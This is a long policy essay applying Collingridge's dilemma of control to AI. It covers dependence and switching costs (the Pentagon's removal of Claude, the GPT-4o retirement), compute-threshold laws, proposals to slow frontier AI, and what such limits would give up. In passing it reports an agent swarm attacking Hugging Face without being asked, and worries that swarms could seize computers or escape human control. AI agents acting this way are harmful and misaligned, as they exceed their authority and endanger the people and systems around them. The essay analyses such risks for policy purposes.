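Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he believed that people can never prove their decisions right, only look for mistakes in them. He advised officials to prefer decisions that are corrigible, meaning that a mistake comes to light quickly, does little damage and costs little to correct.

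*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 review by Genus and Stirling, lists the features that Collingridge thought made a technology hard to correct: long construction times, large units, high capital requirements and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Smaller units may cost more for what they produce, but their owners can stop after building a few.

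Collingridge also described how planners can create the dependence they expect. Electricity planners who feared shortages built enough power stations to meet high forecasts of demand. Consumers then used more electricity because supply was plentiful, and the growth seemed to confirm the forecasts. AI companies could do the same with data centres if plentiful computing power leads customers to build products that need it, and those products then justify building more.

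Keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and Croy objects that in the early years nobody can tell how much to spend on this. In 1908 no one could measure how exhaust fumes affected city air or estimate the damage, so no one could compare the cost of monitoring the fumes with the cost of the harm. Collingridge's advice therefore needs some of the prediction he had ruled out.

For example, suppose a hospital pays 2 a year to keep its old booking system working alongside an AI one. Giving up the AI system after five years would cost 60 without the old system and 20 with it. The hospital would have spent 10 to save 40, so the old system is worth keeping if the chance of having to change is above 25 per cent. When the technology is new, the hospital would have to guess that chance and both costs of changing. Croy's advice is more modest. He wants developers to make sure that some, but not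 all, of the alternatives they pursue are easy to correct.

### How technologies become entrenched

The word "control" suggests that someone directs a technology. Genus and Stirling think it makes technology sound too much like a machine, and they would rather talk about qualities such as care and accountability. Their objection applies to AI, whose direction depends on laboratories, investors, customers, regulators and courts. A government has several ways to influence that direction, but none is decisive on its own.

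Genus and Stirling also discuss Collingridge's neglected work on how established interests keep a technology in place. Competing firms may all improve the same design instead of trying others. Experts who work for large organisations tend to be optimistic about their employers' products. In the 1930s one scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

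If this account is right, entrenchment is partly a matter of choice. A government that subsidises one favoured technology makes it harder to change course later, and Genus and Stirling take Collingridge's work as a reason to avoid such subsidies. But they question his preference for small, reversible steps, because a problem like climate change needs large, rapid ones. He also doesn't explain how the people a technology affects should get a say in decisions about it.

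The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and concludes that it is real but that regulators have often overcome it. They did well when a new product caused harm in a familiar way, such as a new engine emitting gases that chemists already understood. Regulators also did well with civil aviation and, the article argues, nuclear power. In both fields the risks were hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of expert organisations ran the equipment and could build in several layers of protection.

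Regulators had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, such as the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer. They also struggled with technologies whose effects depend on how people respond to them, such as smartphones, and with loosely defined groups of techniques that share one name. The law article puts AI in this last group, where a rule aimed at the name may cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

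The dilemma is probably harder to escape for everyday uses of AI than for the training of new models, so the two may deserve different treatment. Only a few companies train the most capable models, as only a few organisations run nuclear plants, whereas chatbots in schools and offices, like smartphones, have many users.

### How dependence raises the cost of precaution

Precaution means giving up more once people depend on a technology, mainly because substitutes get worse when nobody uses them. Workers lose skills, organisations close the systems they used before, and software companies build products around one supplier. Knowledge of alcohol fuel faded in a similar way once leaded petrol dominated the market.

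A 2025 study of four Polish clinics offers some evidence that AI can have this effect on skills. The clinics had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without it, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. But the researchers did not assign doctors at random, and the clinics carried out more examinations after introducing AI, so tiredness may explain some of the fall.

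The table uses invented figures to show how the case for a restriction changes as substitutes decay. The possible harm grows with the benefits and is always twice as large.

| Years since launch | Benefit | Share that substitutes could supply | Cost of switching | Cost of precaution | Possible harm | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 per cent | 1 | 3 | 40 | 8 per cent |
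| 3 | 60 | 70 per cent | 5 | 23 | 120 | 19 per cent |
| 5 | 100 | 40 per cent | 15 | 75 | 200 | 38 per cent |

If substitutes had kept supplying 90 per cent of the benefit, and the cost of switching had grown only in proportion to the benefit, the probability needed would have stayed at about 8 per cent. A regulator who waits for better evidence may therefore find that the standard of evidence required has risen faster than the evidence has improved.

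### How much people depend on AI

AI use has spread quickly among consumers, firms and especially programmers, but people can use something daily without depending on it. Half of American chatbot users would have given up every chatbot for a month for less than $12, so most consumers probably still have other ways of doing the same things. Firms are spending more on AI, but that does not show whether they could manage without it.

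Software companies seem to depend on AI more. Code that an AI has written keeps working if the AI disappears, but someone must be able to repair it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people no longer review every change, so its engineers may know parts of their own product less well than they used to. If that is common, giving up AI coding tools would leave such firms both slower and less able to repair their own code.

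The reaction when a company or government withdraws a model is a more direct sign of dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its 2024 model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner and some because they had come to treat it as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company retired the model for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

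GPT-5 could do most of the same work, but it was not a substitute for people who valued GPT-4o as a companion. The 0.1 per cent figure suggests that few people felt this way, though it is probably an underestimate because free users could no longer choose the old model. The extra six months seem to have been long enough for most people to move on. OpenAI could also reverse its first decision in days, which made it an easily corrected mistake in Collingridge's sense.

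### The Defense Department's removal of Claude

The US Defense Department found it harder to replace Claude in 2026 because its staff had built tools around the model. Anthropic became the first AI company to gain access to the department's classified networks in late 2024. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

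The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 President Trump said the government would stop doing business with the company, and that agencies such as the Defense Department would have six months to phase out its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk the same day.

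On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. She told them to start with critical systems such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. The department also allowed for exemptions after the deadline, according to Alper (2026) in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. On 2 April Davies restarted the 180 days with a nearly identical memo, moving the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May.

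A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the military's secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was easy. Rebuilding the systems around the model was harder. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and choosing targets, included workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

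People also lost the use of what they had learned about Claude's faults. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Some staff replaced Claude slowly because they were still building automated workflows with it. The head of information technology at one federal agency also planned to delay, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle.

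Contractors often did not know where they were using Claude. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Claude by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that software companies buy from and work with one another, so a program's end user may not know that part of it relies on Claude.

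Judge Rita Lin, who blocked the wider measures against Anthropic in March, said that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Fortune. Stopping took about seven months. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said before the September deadline that it had removed more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's software, according to the Turkish news site Harici. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the department's decision to exclude the company. A spokesperson then told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

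Seven months is well short of Saunders's 12 to 18, and the gap resembles the PVC industry's inflated forecasts. But a department can stop using a product before it has a full replacement, and the published accounts do not show how much work became slower or worse. There may also have been exceptions. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reported in June that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was using Claude Mythos, and that a presidential memorandum allowed a waiver for it.

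The department could also turn to other AI companies. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The episode shows that a large and unusually cautious organisation can leave one supplier in months, though with a good deal of trouble. It is weaker evidence about giving up AI altogether, although the staff who went back to Excel could do so because they still had it and knew how to use it.

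### The 2023 pause letter

If dependence on AI keeps growing, a government gives up fewer benefits by acting early. The six-month pause in training that researchers and executives requested in a March 2023 letter would have caused little disruption, because few firms had yet built anything on ChatGPT. Gans noted in June 2024 that the laboratories had ignored the letter, yet none had released a system significantly more powerful than GPT-4. A pause would therefore have deprived users of little in the first year, though it would probably have delayed the better models that came later.

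Amodei thinks a pause would also have achieved little. He wrote in September 2026 that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could have made good use of the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or engage in significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so researchers had almost nothing to study if they wanted to learn how advanced AI might go wrong. He thinks current models can teach them a great deal, which is partly why he now wants to slow down.

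He argues that a pause in 2023 would have had no option value, because nobody would have learned anything during it. That is plausible for research on the models' own behaviour. But he ran one of the companies that the pause would have restricted, and he has the benefit of hindsight, which the letter's signatories did not.

Researchers and governments could also have used the six months to set up ways to report accidents, train independent evaluators, and work out how to check whether a laboratory had stopped training. None of this required a dangerous model. In their July 2026 statement, AI company employees were still asking for the tools to carry out a slowdown. However, six months would probably not have been enough to build those tools, and governments could have started without a pause.

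Amodei's objection is therefore stronger against early restrictions than against early preparation. A government needs some idea of the harm a capability would do before restricting it. Preparing to restrict it later takes much less knowledge, and users lose almost nothing.

### Whether AI fits the pattern

AI differs from Collingridge's cars in some ways that make it easier to control. Nobody in 1908 could have tested a car for its effect on a city's air, but developers can test a model before anyone uses it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests are less useful for harms that build up through use, such as the loss of skills. Those harms grow with dependence, as Collingridge described.

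Users can also replace one model with another far more quickly than a city can replace its roads, so for a long time they would lose little if a single model were restricted. Switching would not protect them from a rule that covered every supplier.

Publishing a model's weights makes control harder than Collingridge described. In his example, the car became difficult to change over decades, as people built more around it. A developer loses control of published weights at once, even if only a hundred people have downloaded them, so it has to find any serious danger before release.

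A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to worry that the supplier will withdraw it. But open weights can also make it almost impossible for a government to restrict a dangerous model, so a policy on them has to weigh the two effects against each other.

### Keeping later restrictions affordable

Governments and firms can reduce the cost of a future restriction without restricting anything now. The Defense Department's experience suggests they should begin by recording where they use AI and who supplies it. If contractors had kept such records, they would not have needed to search their software in the summer of 2026.

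An organisation can also make sure it can change supplier. In June 2026 Trump signed a presidential memorandum on AI in national security, which Breaking Defense reported on. According to MeriTalk, it gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying rules so they can quickly bring in models from several companies. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes this as a safeguard against any one company becoming a choke point. A second supplier is useful only if staff have tested its model on their own work and know its faults.

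The memorandum also bars companies from disabling systems that the government uses. This protects agencies from losing a tool during an operation. But switching off a model is one of the few quick ways to deal with a danger that appears after release, so the rule could make precaution harder, depending on what exceptions it allows.

If many AI models were restricted at once, organisations would need fallbacks that do not use AI, and these work only if people practise using them. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that heavy use of autopilots was weakening their skills. For the same reason, a hospital could have its doctors read some scans without AI each month.

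Gans suggests running small experiments with AI to find harms while the damage is still limited. These experiments would also give officials some of the early knowledge that Collingridge thought they would lack. A school district that tried AI tutors in a few schools could stop without retraining every teacher, and could compare those schools with others.

Croy's objection still applies, because fallbacks cost money and nobody knows exactly how likely a restriction is. But the chance of losing a particular model no longer looks small. In less than a year OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the Defense Department lost Claude, and the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline. An organisation that relies on one model therefore has good reason to pay for a second supplier. Losing all capable AI at once is much less likely, so a fallback without AI makes sense mainly where failure would be dangerous,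 as in hospitals, power grids and military command.

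## Limits aimed only at the most capable systems

Regulators have often restricted one part of a useful technology and left the rest in use. How much the public lost depended on where regulators drew the line and how easily people could get around it. Advocates of limits on frontier AI want to draw such a line above the systems that most people use.

### Antibiotics, X-rays and gene splicing

In the late 1940s American researchers discovered that small doses of antibiotics in feed made farm animals grow faster, and farmers in many countries began using them. Constant low doses also favour resistant bacteria, which people can catch. In 1969 a British committee recommended that farmers stop using medically important antibiotics to promote growth. The EU ended the use of the last antibiotic growth promoters in 2006. Vets could still prescribe antibiotics for sick animals, and doctors could still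 use all the same drugs as before.

The regulators drew this line according to why a drug was given, and the loss was small. In Denmark, which acted early, farms used about half as much antibiotic in 2001 as in 1994. Young pigs had more diarrhoea for a while, and a panel convened by the World Health Organization put the extra cost of producing a pig at about 1 per cent. But farmers could still give the same drug to the same herd by calling it treatment. In the Netherlands, sales of antibiotics for treating animals nearly doubled between the late 1990s and 2007, and use fell only after the government set national targets.

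X-rays were easier to control. From the 1920s shoe shops installed X-ray machines to show customers how new shoes fitted, and American shops had about 10,000 of them by the early 1950s. The machines exposed children and shop assistants to radiation for almost no benefit, since an assistant could measure a foot by hand. Pennsylvania banned them in 1957, and by 1970 the other states had either banned them or regulated them so strictly that shops gave them up. Hospitals and dentists kept their X-ray machines because the rules depended on who operated a machine and why. Inspectors could enforce the rules in shops because a large cabinet meant for customers to use was hard to hide.

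Gene splicing, in which researchers move DNA from one organism into another, is the closest of these cases to AI because scientists restricted it before it had harmed anyone. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the suspension with precautions matched to the risk. Researchers could do low-risk experiments in ordinary laboratories, but riskier ones required sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

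The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into rules for its grant-holders in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the experiments proved safer than feared. Human insulin made by gene-spliced bacteria went on sale in 1982. Its makers had avoided the strictest rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. The limits set at Asilomar were largely guesswork, but they held because few laboratories had the skills to break them, and most of those laboratories depended on the same funders.

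### Duties triggered by computing power or revenue

Most existing laws on frontier AI let developers build and sell any model, but impose duties on those whose models or businesses are above a certain size. Legislators usually measure a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

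The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires developers to publish information about a new model's risks when they release it and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois SB 315 has the same kind of threshold.

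Good estimates of what these duties cost are hard to find. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 per cent. That figure covers products such as recruitment software, not frontier models. For a frontier developer, the main cost is probably staff. If a company needed 30 people at $500,000 each, it would spend $15 million a year. That is 3 per cent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 0.03 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Users would not notice unless the work delayed a release.

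### Testing, release delays and speed limits

These laws mostly don't require a developer to get a government's permission before releasing a model, a step Amodei has asked for. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he called for mandatory tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that by November he wanted the authorities to be able to block models they judged unsafe.

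A test before release leaves existing models on sale, so users would lose only the new model's extra benefits while they waited. Anthropic has already delayed some launches voluntarily by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

Amodei's September essay went beyond testing because of an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards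 and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should begin voluntarily because passing laws takes time.

His November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two principles would directly slow development. One is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The other is "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capabilities before safety and security have caught up, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

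The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this could increase the risk of people losing control of AI. The process has partly begun. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help.

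Amodei suggested that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If a company finished a new model every three months, a 14-day wait would mean its researchers used the previous model for the first 15 per cent of each quarter. With a 90-day wait, they would almost always be one model behind. The wait itself would not stop the company from selling the new model, so customers would lose nothing at first, but later models would reach them more slowly.

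Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment with its developers' goals. If research now moves twice as fast as it did a year ago, a six-week delay could hold back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, including some of its most senior capability researchers.

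Critics doubt that such rules would bind a reluctant company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the principles but expects that companies could write risk reports that satisfy a law without revealing much. He points out that the leading laboratories already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He adds that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing down is not enough and has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

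### Plan A and the MIRI treaty

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a detailed story in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The plan reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. It also limits which models companies may use for research and sets a monthly ceiling on risk.

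Among these designs, Plan A does the most to protect customers' access to AI while progress slows. It allows companies to keep building data centres while governments hold back improvements in algorithms, so customers' guaranteed share would provide a growing amount of computing power. If the stock of chips doubled every year, a guaranteed 30 per cent would provide more computing power after two years than the entire stock did at the start.

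Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, want a much stricter limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who owned more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

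The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train new ones of that size. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and it could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful capabilities. They say that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but defend this one on the grounds that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

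| Design | What it limits or requires | Whom it covers | What stays available |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | All models whose developers comply |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly published information and incident reports | Developers above a compute or revenue threshold | All models |
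| Amodei's mandatory tests | Release of models that fail | Frontier developers | Existing models, and new ones that pass |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of a new model to build its successor | Frontier developers | Existing models, and sales of new ones |
| Plan A | Pace of research, and risk each month | Frontier developers in the US, China and elsewhere | Existing models, with a guaranteed share of computing power |
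| MIRI treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Anyone who trains large models or owns many AI chips | Existing models, and smaller new ones |

All six designs would leave current models on sale, so people would lose far less under any of them than by giving up AI. The designs differ in how long they would postpone better models.

### Who would pay for extra safety work

Safety research also needs computing power, which developers have to take from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether it should come from customers or from capability research, the work that makes models stronger. Customers lose in both cases, because they either get less computing power now or wait longer for better models.

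Gan models one laboratory's progress from AI that can automate coding to AI that, in the words of his companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), "dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory doubles its computing power every six months and devotes 50 per cent of it to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

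In the main version, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during those 18 months is 75 per cent. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and also tries 25 per cent. Safety research steadily lowers the danger, and knowledge gained early helps for longer.

A regulator then decides that customers may lose up to 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The model assumes that value to customers rises with the square root of their computing power. Cutting their share from 45 to 35 per cent therefore takes away 22 per cent of their computing power but only 11.5 per cent of its value, and it nearly triples the share for safety, from 5 to 15 per cent. If the laboratory does more of the extra safety work early, the results are:

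| Chance of losing control at full speed | With safety work paid for by customers |
|---|---|
| 75 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 14 per cent |

No model is delayed in this version. Letting the regulator also slow capability research would improve the result by less than one percentage point.

Moving a little computing power from capability research to safety reduces the danger 25 per cent more than moving the same amount from customers, because it also gives safety researchers more time. But customers lose 68 per cent more this way, because they wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the laboratory could give them once it finished its capability research.

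Whether computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much of the freed computing power customers could use. If they could use all of it, their share would rise to 95 per cent, and the computing power for safety should come from them. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45 per cent and they would lose much less by waiting, so it should come from capability research. The answer changes when customers' share afterwards is about 63.5 per cent.

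Gan's starting shares may also be wrong. He reports that, according to its 2026 accounts, one frontier laboratory devoted at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power to uses other than serving paying customers. When capability research takes more than about 64 per cent, slowing it forgoes less benefit than taking computing power from customers, because each small cut delays new models by less. A larger safety budget has a similar effect, since each further unit taken from customers matters more to them as their share shrinks.

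Gan also set the productivity of safety research in the model high enough that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of losing control from 75 to 40 per cent. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, slowing capability research would reduce the danger less than taking computing power from customers, because the laboratory would spend longer with dangerous models while learning little. He also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top experts, that no rival responds, and that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research. He presents the results as conditional on risk judgements, not as forecasts.

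If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, a regulator could reduce the danger a good deal without delaying any model. But someone who accepts the 75 per cent figure would hardly be satisfied with 51 per cent, and would probably want a larger sacrifice. In Gan's model, slowing the frontier starts to make sense at that point.

### The unused value of existing models

People probably use existing models for only a small part of what the models could do. If so, benefits can keep growing for years under a limit, as more people adopt the models and learn to use them well.

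Earlier technologies spread slowly even after they worked. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories around 1900, almost two decades after the first power stations opened. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Large gains came in the 1920s, once they put a motor on each machine and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work. Motors also improved over those decades, but much of the gain came from reorganisation.

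Wider use of existing models could keep AI's benefits growing during a limit on the most capable systems. Suppose, as an invented example, that existing models could bring benefits of 100 a year if everyone used them well, and that people currently get 20. If wider use raises those benefits by 25 per cent a year, they will take about seven years to approach 100. A limit of one or two years would end well before then.

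Some evidence supports this. The latest growth in consumer surplus from chatbots came from new users, and most OpenRouter traffic already goes to models well below the best. Even one of Plan A's harshest critics, who wants to ban the creation of all new models, commented on its announcement that he would let people keep using models already in wide use.

But slow adoption does not prove that existing models would be enough. A hospital may hold back because today's models make too many mistakes, which better training or fine-tuning may fix. In that case the hospital needs the next model to get the benefits, and existing models cannot provide part of the 100 in the example. Programmers also tend to switch to new models quickly, so the argument is stronger for ordinary consumers than for software companies.

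The rules also have to let people improve the tools around an existing model, because much of a model's usefulness comes from the programs that give it documents, let it run code or check its answers. A limit on training would still let developers build these programs, but a ban on all further work on a model, including fixing its faults, would give up more benefits than its supporters usually intend.

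### Holding the line as capabilities get cheaper

A threshold based on training compute becomes less accurate over time, because developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling by roughly two-thirds a year. DeepSeek-R1 rivalled leading American models, but its training took less than half the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the EU would have to designate such a model individually.

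The table covers a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the level at which California's law applies, and assumes that the compute it needs falls by two-thirds each year. The last column assumes 16 H100 chips, the largest group that the MIRI treaty would allow outside a monitored facility, running at half their peak speed.

| Years from now | Compute needed | Training time on 16 chips |
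|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 200 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 22 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 3 months |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | About a day |

In practice, so few chips might not have enough memory to train such a model. Progress might also slow under a limit, since researchers need large computers to discover and test better methods. One commenter on Plan A thought that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on scale. Another expected researchers to publish a method efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, and concluded that governments should restrict the spread of such research. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A would slow work on algorithms but keep the ideas public.

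Regulators could lower the compute threshold as methods improved, but each reduction would extend the rules to smaller companies and eventually universities. Regulators could also judge models by their capabilities, as Amodei proposes. That tracks the danger better, but it requires tests people trust. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over whether an ability that Claude Fable 5 had demonstrated was dangerous or commonplace.

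A speed limit on AI research would need inspectors to distinguish one use of a model from another, as the antibiotic rules did. Gan notes that outsiders can count chips and that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Both would find it much harder to tell capability research from safety research, and legitimate safety work can also make models stronger. A company could evade the limit by relabeling its work, much as Dutch farmers could. Evaluators inside the company would make relabeling harder, but only if they could see what its researchers were doing.

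For a year or two, governments could probably enforce a limit by watching a few companies and their largest data centres, much as a few funders enforced the Asilomar limits. To enforce one for ten years, they would have to monitor far smaller groups of chips, restrict research, or both. The MIRI treaty includes both, and MIRI warns that advances in AI could still make it less effective. A long limit would therefore restrict many people who have no intention of building a frontier model, and its cost would grow even if existing models stayed on sale.

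## What limits on the most capable systems would still give up

A limit on the most capable systems gives up little only if most of AI's benefits come from systems below the limit. That is fairly easy to believe about translation, spam filters and homework, but harder to believe about cures for cancer. Opponents of pacing also argue that slowing frontier development would eventually hold back cheap AI, protect the leading companies from competition and let China take over.

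### Cures that need better models

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that "powerful AI" could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Such a system would design and direct experiments as well as analyse their results. He thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

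If he is right that such a system would make research run ten times as fast, a limit that postponed it by a year would leave patients with medicine nine ordinary years behind what they would otherwise have had, assuming medicine advanced at its ordinary speed in the meantime. That gap would remain after the system arrived, until progress levelled off.

Amodei admits that delay would harm people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an August 2025 interview, John Collison asked him whether the bigger danger was slowing progress too much. He replied that accepting economic growth of 9 per cent a year instead of 10 could provide insurance against AI's risks. After ten years the slower economy would be about 9 per cent smaller,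 or roughly a year behind the faster one. This comparison depends on the assumed 10 per cent growth, a rate that no rich country has sustained.

He also says his predictions about medicine are guesses. Nobody knows which future model, if any, could do what he describes, so nobody can say whether a particular limit would delay it.

Even a brilliant model would have to wait for experiments. Cells can take weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and trials in people often take years, which is why Amodei expects a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one. If a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve, making discovery ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 7.3.

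Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for a fatal lung disease. It chose the candidate in early 2021 and published the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients in 2025, when larger trials were still needed.

Amodei answers that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. But those trials finished quickly partly because the disease was spreading fast. A cancer trial that measures survival has to follow patients until enough of them have died to compare the treatments.

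### AlphaFold and other narrow systems

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can make a large contribution to science without being a frontier system. Google DeepMind built it to predict the shape a protein folds into from the protein's sequence of chemical units. That shape largely determines what the protein does, and working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. The company has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

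Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than 1/3,000 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and below even the level at which MIRI's treaty would begin monitoring. DeepMind could have built it under any of the current proposals for limiting frontier AI.

AlphaFold solved one well-defined problem, and DeepMind could train it on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades. Few fields have a collection like that. Amodei describes AlphaFold as a narrow tool that shows what broader systems might do. A chemist can't use it to decide which disease to work on or to find out why an experiment failed.

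Narrow systems can also be large. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's limit would therefore forbid a successor of the same size unless the inspectors made an exception.

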